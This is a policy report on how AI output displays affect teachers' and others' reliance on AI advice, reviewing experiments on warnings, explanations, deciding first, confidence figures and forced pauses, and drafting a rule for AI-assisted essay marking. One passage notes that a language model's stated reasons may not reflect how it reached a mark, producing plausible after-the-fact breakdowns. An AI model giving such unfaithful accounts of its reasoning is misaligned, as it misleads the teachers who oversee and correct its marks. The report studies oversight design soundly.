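In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires beside COMPAS scores. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not whether they would grant bail. Participants also became no better at picking out the defendants who reoffended.

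The result was the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that machine predictions are not very accurate. The warnings also left bail decisions unchanged when participants did not first decide without the machine's prediction, which suggests that the result was not just due to people sticking to their first answers. Only a combination of feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings clearly made participants follow the advice less, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that they then followed it less when it was closer to the truth.

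A warning can change someone's estimate without changing their decision. If a judge refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, a warning that lowers her estimate from 70% to 60% doesn't help the defendant. A regulator who asked only whether warnings make users more doubtful would count this warning as a success.

The participants may also have relied on the machine too little for a warning to matter. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had asked lay people to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. After seeing a prediction from a program that was right 68% of the time, these people could change their answers. The advice had only a small effect. They followed it more when the researchers paid them to do so, but not when the researchers paid them for correct answers or told them after each case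 whether the defendant had reoffended.

Three later experiments had more encouraging results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to judge whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells in an invented diagnostic task. A simulated AI proposed a diagnosis for 60 samples and was wrong on the ten with one particular 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias. The table gives the share of samples with that mix that they misclassified.

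| Experiment | Message about AI error | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | None | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment is the clearest success for warnings. Participants who read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased made far fewer errors, both with the AI and afterwards. But when the third experiment repeated the second with the same message, people who had read the warning followed wrong advice almost as often as those who hadn't. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in the last phase, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI.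 The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, though, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected anyone.

Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In their first experiment, the group told "20% wrong" did better than the group told "80% correct", but the difference was far from statistically significant. Knowing how often a tool errs is also not enough. The students who read nothing about errors followed the wrong advice most often, even though they later guessed an error rate of 22% on average, the closest of the three groups to the true 17%.

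Warnings may have done more in the tissue task than for bail for several reasons. Participants could check the AI's answer by looking carefully at which colour was more common, but nobody can tell from a defendant's record that a prediction is wrong. The AI's errors were also all on one type of sample, so an attentive participant could learn which samples to check. Finally, the AI had more influence to begin with. In the third experiment, people got 4% of the critical samples wrong without the AI and 35% wrong when they used it without a warning. If these differences explain the results, a warning is more likely to help with an essay-marking tool that regularly overlooks footnotes than with a dropout score, which a counsellor cannot check until the pupil has left or graduated.

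Requiring the same warning on every product would also discourage teachers from using tools whose suppliers had already fixed the bias. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a teacher find the flaw in an AI's mark, or it could just make the mark more convincing. Which effect it has matters more now that language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer.

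In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether secondary-school students had passed a course, and the other half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain amount. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Some were given no reasons for the prediction, while others also read the model's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

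The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when they read neutral reasons than none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase appeared to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive reasons slowed people's decisions but did not increase agreement further, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

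The finding on accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because a study with 80 people per type of display could easily miss a small gain. The model was right about 70% of the time, so if explanations made people accept both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. But this kind of gain would not justify a rule requiring explanations, because it comes from agreeing with the tool more often, and a school could get a larger gain by letting the tool decide.

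Explanations seem to help most when they make an output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the output took less effort than doing the task. For the history grader, this favours reasons such as "the essay gives no date for the treaty", which a teacher can check in seconds, over ones such as "the argument lacks depth", which she can check only by reading the whole essay and judging it herself. A rule that simply required an explanation would allow both.

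The reader's expertise may also matter. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of published studies, describes a study in which explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. A newly qualified teacher may therefore benefit less from an explanation than an experienced colleague, despite needing more help.

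### Deciding before seeing the output

If an AI's mark acts as an anchor, an obvious remedy is to have the teacher mark first. The closest evidence is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. One group chose a response to a teaching scenario and gave reasons for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, while the other saw the recommendation first. Misleading advice had less effect on the group that decided first.

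The paper also acknowledges that a teacher who has committed herself to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. By the formula above, resisting good advice could cancel the benefit if the tool is usually right.

Order also matters outside education. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 US adults to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews, in random order. The summary swayed them more if they read it before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Shopping opinions have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show that reading the reviews first led to better choices.

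Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes had more effect on their opinions. This shows that people can badly misjudge what has influenced them, which is a problem for a rule like Oklahoma's on the primary basis for a grade.

Software can also undo the benefit of deciding first by showing the person's answer to the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, some doctors entered their own diagnoses before getting the AI's opinion, and the AI tended to repeat them. Its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the AI had given its opinion first. A teacher who enters a 12 and then sees the AI propose a 12 may feel reassured, but the match is not independent confirmation if the AI had seen her mark. A rule requiring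 teachers to decide first would also need to keep their marks hidden from the AI until it had produced its own.

### Confidence figures

Ideally, a confidence figure would help a teacher decide when to rely on the tool and when to rely on her own judgment, but people do not always use it that way. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about two experiments on the subject.

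In one study, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it was 95% confident. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence, because the fact-checkers acted as if their own information was more accurate than it was.

In one study, more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, the help made no difference to their accuracy. It improved their accuracy when the AI was confident, especially that a case was negative, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

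Moehring's two reasons are that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and that they treated it as new evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. The second mistake could easily occur in schools. Suppose a counsellor starts from even odds that a pupil will drop out, and his poor attendance raises her estimate to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A tool that uses only the same attendance record also gives 60%. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she multiplies the odds to get 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%, although she has learned nothing new. A list of the data behind the score would at least let her notice the overlap.

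The radiologists' results suggest that a screen should show the AI's output only when its confidence is high. But the medical review found just two studies on displaying an AI's certainty, and one of them conflicts with this. In that study, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the displayed certainty was very high. Hiding uncertain outputs also wouldn't help if the confidence figure were wrong, as it would have been if the gun detector at Kenwood really gave 90% confidence that a bag of Doritos was a gun.

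Regulators would also have to choose a format, such as "20% wrong" or "80% correct". Vicente and Matute compared these two wordings and cite two earlier comparisons. In a letter-detection task, the wording affected how people used the aid. In a survival exercise, the wording made no difference, but people accepted less advice when they saw either figure than when they saw none.

None of these experiments compared a percentage with a count or with a word such as "probably", so the choice between those formats has to be based on other arguments. A count such as "40 of 100 pupils with this flag left school" specifies the group, which would prevent the misreading that Turnitin's percentages can cause. The word "probably" needs no arithmetic, but one counsellor may take it to mean 55% and another 90%.

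### Forced pauses and questions

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts quick acceptance by making people do something before they can go on, such as commit to an answer, wait, or respond to a question. Making a teacher mark first is one example. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

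In the best-known test with AI advice, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, steps that forced people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But Ghosh and colleagues note that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Suppliers competing for schools' business therefore have a reason to leave such steps out, which is an argument for a rule requiring them.

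Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A compulsory pause may therefore help these people least, even though they need it most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions instead of delays. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group looked for assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions seemed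 no better than asking one, and possibly worse. In this case, a regulator would have chosen the wrong design by relying on user surveys or by assuming that two safeguards are better than one.

Extra time alone may not make people better at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This is only a correlation, so it may reflect harder cases or warier people. Participants with more at stake also took longer, but they tended to accept more wrong advice, though that difference was not statistically significant.

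Having teachers mark essays before seeing the AI's mark takes far more time than a 30-second wait. Suppose a teacher takes ten minutes to mark an essay herself and four to check an AI's mark. Checking 120 essays then takes 8 hours instead of 20, but she loses that 12-hour saving if she must mark every essay first. The school could limit the requirement to essays near the pass mark. If those were a fifth of the total, the extra work would be 24 × 6 minutes, or 2.4 hours. But a teacher asked to mark an essay first would then know that the tool had placed it near the pass mark, so the school would need to add some other essays at random.

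### What a better screen could not fix

All these features depend on the person checking an output knowing what would make it wrong and having a reason to care. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where neither was certain. For three months they followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 university statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

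The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter the conversations
- save some for later
- discuss them on a shared page
- send messages to students
- receive comments on their own feedback

The sixth change was to the assistant, whose instructions the researchers revised in line with the tutors' earlier feedback.

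The tutors liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the shared page, which gave them a sense of community. All but one rated their own mastery of the task higher than before. But they still could not tell whether their work mattered. Their feedback led to only one revision because the lecturer had wanted to check its quality before students used a revised assistant. Showing reviewers the effect of their work therefore also depends on the organisation regularly acting on their feedback.

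The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show where reviewers disagree and help them discuss it, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Similarly, if a history department has not agreed how many marks an essay should lose for a weak conclusion, a teacher cannot work out from a warning or a pause whether the tool's mark of 12 is too high.

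Some tutors enjoyed the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. The researchers see a danger in encouraging this, because people who learn their standards from a system are less able to judge it independently. The study was small, the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors, so it is better evidence about what makes people willing to do oversight than about how well they do it.

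### Which features could a rule require?

None of these studies measured practising teachers' decisions about real pupils, so the last column below is a judgement about how far the results apply to schools.

| Feature | Best evidence | Direction of effect | Setting | Support for a mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Vicente and Matute; Engel and Grgić-Hlača | Fewer wrong outputs accepted in some tests; no change in bail decisions | Simulated diagnosis and bail | Weak, especially for a standard warning on every tool |
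| Explanation | Marusich and colleagues; studies cited in *AI Watchdog* | More reliance, partly on wrong outputs; helpful when it makes checking easy | Predicting exam results and incomes; various tasks | Weak for explanations in general; some for pointing to evidence that a teacher can check quickly |
| Deciding first | *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations* | Less influence from misleading advice; possible resistance to good advice | Trainee teachers' responses to scenarios | The strongest of the six, but only where a wrong decision would be serious enough to justify the time |
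| Confidence figure | Experiments described by Krass | People under-used a confident AI; an unsure one made radiologists less accurate | Fact-checking and chest X-rays | Weak, with no clear winner among the formats |
| Forced pause or question | Ghosh and colleagues; studies cited in *AI Watchdog* | Less over-reliance in some tasks; no benefit in psychiatry | AI-assisted writing; violence-risk judgements | Weak for a uniform pause; specific questions deserve a trial |
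| Tools for reviewers | Faas and colleagues | More interesting work and more contact with colleagues; accuracy unmeasured | University tutors overseeing a chatbot | None yet |

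## How a school authority could write and enforce a rule

A school authority that wants teachers to mark some essays before seeing the AI's mark has to get the supplier to build the screen that way. A year later, it has to check whether teachers are catching the tool's errors. Many authorities employ nobody who could do either job. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many US districts lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims or to negotiate contracts that protect them. SREB, an education body for southern US states, also points to administrators' lack of AI expertise. Schools therefore need a display rule that a small staff can enforce.

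### Tools an authority could use

Most of the tools below exist for other purposes. The last two columns suggest how each could apply to a display.

| Tool | Who holds it | What it can require of a display | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | School authority | Any feature the supplier agrees to build | Staff compare the screen with the contract |
| Public inventory of algorithms | Authority or state | A published picture of the current screen | A teacher or parent sees a different screen |
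| Decision log | Authority, using the supplier's records | A record of the AI's mark, the final mark and the screen version | Entries are missing, or teachers change almost no marks |
| Staged pilot | Authority and an outside evaluator | Good results from teachers using the actual screen | Teachers miss too many errors |
| Audit | State or outside auditor | Good results from the current version | The auditor's results are worse than the supplier's |
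| Certification | Certifying body, or the supplier itself | Compliance with a published standard | Somebody complains or makes a spot check |
| Staff training | Authority | Nothing, though it can teach staff to read the display | Staff do badly on test essays |
| Appeal | Pupil or parent | Disclosure of the AI's mark, and a fresh mark | Reviewers overturn many marks |

The contract is the most powerful of these because it needs no new law and the authority can refuse to buy. But public agencies make little use of it in standard purchasing. According to an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, they usually look at cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing regulations, and may not ask about bias testing or how a model makes decisions.

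An authority can build on existing guidance. The Center for Assessment's *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (2026) sets out the kinds of language that states should put in tenders and contracts when suppliers use AI in state tests. It has separate parts on scoring and on reporting and interpretation, and a state could put its display requirements there.

The wording of a term largely determines whether a small staff can enforce it. Lawyers are likely to argue over a clause requiring an "intuitive interface". If the clause instead requires the tool to hide its mark until the teacher has saved hers, an administrator with a test account can check compliance in five minutes.

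Standard forms would also save work. In a guide for state agencies, Bellwether (2026) recommends requiring suppliers to disclose their evaluation results. It suggests templates that would show, among other things, whether a supplier runs regression tests, which repeat old cases after an update to check whether the results have changed. An authority could also use a template to request a dated picture of each screen and results from teachers who used it.

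Training is a poor substitute for these requirements because it leaves a bad screen in place. A rule that relied on training would also probably protect pupils in high-poverty districts least. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Human Infrastructure to Mitigate AI Fairness Harms in K-12 Education* cites research by RAND, a US policy institute, which found that half of the country's school districts had provided no training on AI and that high-poverty districts were less likely than others to have provided any.

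### Two proposals for US schools

J.B. Branch, who wrote the procurement memo, wants states and the US Department of Education to use powers they already have. The memo proposes six steps:

1. Set statewide guardrails for buying AI.
2. Require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems.
3. Prohibit or strictly limit predictive policing and analytics derived from law enforcement in schools.
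4. Encourage continuing performance monitoring and incident response.
5. Create state programmes for technical assistance and supplier accountability.
6. Train superintendents and senior administrators.

Branch argues that districts that skip such steps already face legal risks. A tool that affects discipline or eligibility may breach federal laws against discrimination by race, sex or disability, particularly if it was trained on biased records. Tools that handle sensitive information about pupils may also breach privacy law.

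None of the six steps is specifically about displays, but the impact assessment could cover them. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model state law, defines this assessment as a documented evaluation of a system's purpose, data sources, accuracy, fairness, bias testing and human-oversight measures. To evaluate the human-oversight measures, a state could ask for evidence that teachers catch errors on the screen they will use. But the model law is for tools that interact directly with pupils, so it may not cover a marking tool that only teachers see.

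The memo uses the Kenwood case as an example of inaccurate threat detection. Incident response, the fourth step, would be more likely than an accuracy assessment to uncover the missed cancellation, but only after it had happened once. The memo recommends only that states encourage incident response, not that they require it.

Brookings proposes a slower introduction, in which a product has to earn wider use:

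| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Semester 0 | The district prepares and trains teachers |
| Semesters 1–2 | Low-stakes classrooms try the tool, and an independent evaluator audits it for 8 to 12 weeks |
| Semesters 3–4 | A limited group, for instance 5% of pupils, uses it, and the evaluator reviews it again |
| Year 3 onward | The whole district may use it, and the state audits it every year |

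During the pilot, the district's AI team and the supplier's engineers document every decision and send weekly logs to the evaluator, which could be a university research centre. The tool advances only if it meets benchmarks for learning gains and equity that the district registered beforehand. District-wide use begins about 30 months after the start, and only if two successive evaluations are positive.

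Brookings would also have education departments list every algorithm in a public inventory and require districts to keep "versioned" decision logs for at least five years. Suppliers would publish model cards and let qualified outsiders test their algorithms with unusual cases through a programming interface. These tests would not cover the display, because a programming interface returns the output without the screen. Brookings also proposes a permanent network of volunteer districts, which would be more useful for testing displays. The network could run randomised trials of new tools every term, and some could compare displays.

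The staged plan has two weaknesses as a check on displays. First, its groups may be too small. In a district with 4,000 pupils, a 5% group has 200. If each pupil writes one essay a term and the tool gets a tenth of the marks wrong, the evaluator sees 20 wrong marks a term, which is too few to tell a good screen from a mediocre one. Second, the screen may change over 30 months, as Turnitin's display of low scores did twice in about half that time. The evaluators' two reports could therefore describe different displays, which is a good reason to record the screen version in every log entry.

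Tuomi's *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain*, a brief for the Council of Europe, proposes adding a registry of problems that schools have observed and how they solved them. Existing registries of AI incidents do not cover education well. If a district discovered that a cancelled alert still looked live on a phone, it could warn every other district with the same product. Tuomi also argues that no predefined checklist can replace negotiation over whether a particular use is justified, because people keep finding new uses for AI. That warning is fair, but a district with no technical staff may find a checklist much easier to use than negotiation.

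### Who should look for bias

Some state guidance tells teachers to watch for bias in the tools they use. Boser and Hensley (2025), in *Our Advice for States Developing AI in Education Policies*, call this short-sighted and cite Oregon's as an example. They argue that most people lack statistical fluency, so industry and regulators should be responsible for identifying bias. They still support teaching data science to teachers who want to look for bias themselves.

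A school authority could detect bias in a marking tool that a teacher could not find in one classroom, even if she were skilled in statistics. Suppose a tool marks second-language writers 0.8 points too low on average, and the difference between its mark and a fair mark has a standard deviation of 2 points across individual essays. If a teacher has three such writers in her class, their average difference could easily be off by 1.2 points (2 ÷ √3) through chance alone, so she cannot tell whether the tool is biased. With 300 such essays, an authority has a margin of about 0.12 points and would see the bias clearly, provided it had fair marks to compare with the tool's.

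If the task is left to industry, suppliers gain little by finding faults in their own products. Regulators don't have this conflict of interest, but they may not have the staff. Teachers notice errors that averages hide, such as a tool taking an ironic sentence literally. It would be sensible to ask teachers to report individual errors and to make the supplier and the authority responsible for finding patterns among them.

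### What England expects of AI products

England already has national standards that partly cover displays. The Department for Education's guidance *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, describes the features generative AI products should have for schools to consider them safe. It is aimed mainly at suppliers and covers tools that automate marking.

The section on manipulation applies to products for teachers as well as pupils, and it is the part most relevant to displays. Products should not:

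- portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence"
- deceive or mislead the user
- steer users towards paid options through biased wording or layouts
- use dark patterns that trick people into actions they did not intend

A marking tool that showed "98% certain" beside a doubtful mark would probably violate the first item. A pre-filled mark with a large "accept" button would be harder to challenge, because a teacher who clicks the button intends to accept the mark.

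Under other parts of the guidance, which concern displays indirectly, suppliers should test their products with a realistic range of users, test new versions for safety before release, support their claims with evidence and provide a formal complaints procedure. A school could ask for the results of the user tests, but the department sets no minimum share of errors that teachers should catch.

The department is much more specific about displays for pupils. It expects products for learners to begin with hints and to show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. These standards are meant to protect pupils' thinking. No similar standard applies to teachers, who may see the AI's mark for an essay before reading it.

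Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose platform serves more than 380,000 educators, published a table describing how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department to develop the standards, so the company presumably understands them well, but the table gives schools no independent evidence that it complies. The meaning of the standards is also still developing, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples for an online resource, produced with the department, on what they mean in practice. Examples of justified and unjustified confidence would help a school more than another supplier's table.

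Self-declaration costs little and at least gives a buyer a statement to hold the supplier to. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed voluntary self-declaration for the security of US school technology, with an online registry of certified products. If there were a similar registry for displays, someone would need to check a sample of the entries, because a supplier can change a display quickly.

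### Who may mark in England

Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, has a firmer rule. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) confirms that exam boards may not award marks using AI alone, because the regulations require human judgement. Ofqual describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training markers and checking their work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, also applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves.

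The position still holds, as Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, does not change the marking rules. The letter covers wearable devices and pupils' misuse of AI in coursework. It also announces forthcoming proposals to change coursework in A-level history and English, which could affect how many essays teachers mark for these qualifications.

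The rule specifies who must decide but not how much involvement is enough. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper, calls the type and degree of human involvement a key regulatory question. One passage in the paper says that AI may not be the "sole or primary marker", which is stricter than barring it only as the sole marker. A tool that proposes every mark for a teacher to confirm is arguably the primary marker, so the difference matters to anyone buying such a tool.

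Williamson compares several ways of combining people and AI:

| Design | Main observations |
|---|---|
| AI marks, and people check a sample | The exam board has to prove that the marks are valid, and somebody has to monitor how well the checking works |
| AI marks, and a person reviews every answer | No gain in efficiency, and a risk of anchoring or uncritical review |
| AI and a person mark separately, and large differences go to a reviewer | Avoids anchoring and helps to monitor markers |
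| AI marks most answers, and people mark those it is likely to get wrong | Pupils' work is marked in different ways, which may be unfair |

Full review can save time if checking an essay is quicker than marking it. But some of that time may be saved by skipping the careful reading that makes a check worthwhile.

Schools and colleges get more practical instructions from the bodies that award their qualifications. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* requires assessors to review every submission in full and evaluate the AI's output critically. Colleges should tell learners that they use AI and must inform NCFE, but they don't need its permission. LSE's *AI assisted marking and feedback* (2025), a London university's guidance for its own staff, says educators should do the primary reading and assessment themselves except in specific circumstances. Both documents govern what the marker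 does but let the supplier decide how the AI's output is displayed, so neither gives an easy way to check whether the marker followed the rules.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports how such rules worked in a year-long pilot with colleges and universities. Jisc, which supports digital technology in UK education, required human oversight throughout. It found that the AI's feedback could steer educators, and that their review risked becoming a glance before clicking "next". Participants had joined to reduce their workload, and carefully reviewing everything would have defeated that purpose.

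Jisc prefers "dual marking", in which the educator makes notes on the work before seeing the AI's feedback. She focuses on the overall quality and a few standout points, while the AI goes through the criteria and writes detailed comments. The educator can then feed her notes into a second AI draft, so a college that wants an independent check should keep the first draft too. Jisc calls the approach successful but gives no figures for time saved or errors caught.

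### A draft rule for AI-assisted grading

An authority with few staff should concentrate on the marks that matter most. Getting Smart's *A Hint is Not a Diploma* sorts school AI into three tiers by how much harm a wrong result could do. Practice questions and hints need only basic monitoring. Dropout dashboards need human review and checks for bias against groups. Tools that influence promotion or graduation need the strongest evidence and a meaningful appeal.

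The following rule is hypothetical. It would apply to essays that a tool marks out of 20 and that count towards promotion or graduation.

1. On a random 10% of essays, the tool hides its mark until the teacher has saved her own. The tool may not use her mark to produce its own. She may revise her mark afterwards.
2. The screen shows the tool's result for each criterion in the mark scheme, as well as the total.
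3. Changing a mark takes no more steps than accepting it.
4. The supplier logs the tool's mark, the teacher's first and final marks, and the versions of the model, prompt and screen. The authority keeps the log for five years.
5. Each term, the authority gives teachers a set of old essays with agreed marks. On half of them, the tool's displayed mark is wrong by at least three points. No mark from this exercise counts for any pupil.
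6. A teacher misses an error if her final mark is closer to the displayed mark than to the agreed one. If teachers miss more than 40% of the errors, the authority suspends the tool until a new version passes.

| Clause | Evidence behind it | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind sample | Misleading advice had less effect on trainee teachers who decided first | The figure of 10% |
| 2. Criteria | Explanations can help when they make an output easy to check | That results by criterion will do so |
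| 3. Equal effort | A default recommendation changed bail decisions in Kentucky | That effort was part of the reason, and would matter in marking |
| 4. Log | Records revealed how often reviewers reversed the AI in Medicare's WISeR scheme | What to record and for how long |
| 5. Planted errors | Researchers use them to measure how many errors people catch | How many to plant and how often |
| 6. Suspension | None for this limit | The 40% limit |

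The blind sample protects only one essay in ten from anchoring. Its main use is to measure how strongly the tool influences marks on the rest. Suppose teachers' first marks differ from the tool's by 2 points on average when they mark blind, and their final marks on the other essays differ by 0.8 points. Because the tool chose the blind essays at random, the difference can be attributed to seeing its mark, which closed about 60% of the gap. The comparison doesn't show whether the marks got better or worse, so the rule also needs planted errors.

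A breakdown of marks by criterion could mislead a teacher. Williamson cites research in which a language model's stated reasons for a rating did not necessarily reflect how it had reached the rating. A tool could therefore produce a total of 12 first and then divide the points plausibly among the criteria. The teacher can still check the breakdown against the essay, but she should not treat it as a record of how the tool marked.

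The third clause would prohibit a screen with a filled-in mark and one "accept" button, because a teacher who disagrees has to delete the number and type another. It would also prohibit asking for a written reason only when a teacher changes a mark. An empty box would comply, as would a row of buttons from 0 to 20.

### What the rule would cost

Take an authority whose teachers mark 5,000 essays a term, and assume as before that marking an essay takes ten minutes and checking an AI's mark takes four. Blind marking then adds six minutes to each of 500 essays:

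5,000 × 10% × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

If the authority also uses 500 old essays for the planted-error test, checking them takes another 33 hours, for a total of 83 hours a term. The tool would otherwise save teachers 500 hours, so the rule takes back about a sixth of that time. For a teacher with 120 essays, that is two hours a term.

Somebody also has to prepare the old essays. Having two examiners mark each of the 500 independently takes 167 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. A state could do this once for all its districts and replace some of the essays each year so that teachers do not memorize them. Reading the logs and dealing with the supplier would take further staff time, which is harder to estimate.

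Whether the rule is worth 83 hours depends on how many wrong marks it prevents, which nobody has measured. An authority could try the rule for two terms and drop the blind sample if teachers' marks hardly moved towards the tool's.

### How the rule could fail

Logging teachers' changes to a tool's marks can discourage them from making corrections. If a head teacher sees that one teacher changed 30% of the tool's marks while her colleagues changed 5%, he may ask her to explain, and next term she will change fewer. A target for changes would be no better, since teachers could meet it by altering good marks. The authority could instead publish figures for each tool and open an individual teacher's record only for an appeal or an investigation. It cannot promise teachers complete anonymity, because assessors remain "fully accountable" for their marks, according to NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*.

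The suspension clause has a similar flaw, because teachers could pass the test by distrusting every mark. An authority might reasonably add a limit on how many correct marks teachers can change in the old essays.

Rubber-stamping is harder to prevent by design. The log could record how long each essay was open, but a teacher can leave an essay open without reading it. Planted errors are a better test, provided teachers do not recognise them. Planted essays can pass unnoticed where schools pool essays and remove the names, but a teacher who marks her own class will know at once that an essay is not by one of her pupils. Where essays are not pooled, the authority would have to hold an announced test session and set a stricter limit, because teachers are likely to be more careful than usual in such a session.

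Getting Smart says that meaningful review requires dedicated time, which the authority controls. Checking 5,000 essays at four minutes each takes 333 hours. If the authority overestimates how much time the tool saves and allows only 150 hours, teachers will have less than two minutes per essay and will skim. The authority would then be at fault, and suspending the tool would punish the supplier for the authority's mistake. An outside auditor should therefore see the timetable as well as the test results.

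Suppliers can also change the screen after the sale. The contract could forbid changes during a marking period, require notice of any others and let the authority cancel if a new version fails the planted-error test. Regression tests would not be enough, because they check the tool's marks but not how teachers respond to them. The supplier itself may not know about every change. Williamson cites a warning that the companies behind language models may change them without notice, so the contract should specify a fixed model version if the model's maker offers one. Strict terms would also delay improvements, so the authority might allow urgent corrections immediately if the supplier tests them afterwards.

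Small districts could not run the test reliably. Suppose a district marks 500 essays a term and plants 25 errors. If its teachers miss 30% of such errors on average, they would still exceed the 40% limit by chance in about one term in ten, and the district would suspend an acceptable tool. If they miss half on average, the district would still keep the tool in about one term in five. With 250 planted errors, each kind of wrong decision would occur in well under 1% of terms. These figures assume that every error is equally easy to spot and every teacher is equally careful, so real results would vary more.

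The state, or a group of districts, would therefore have to run the test and share the results. The state assistance programme in Branch's memo could do this. The small district would still choose its own settings. If the state had tested the tool with an empty mark box and the district's administrator switched on pre-filled marks, the state's results would no longer apply. Somebody in the district would have to log in each term and check that the screen matched the one the state had tested.
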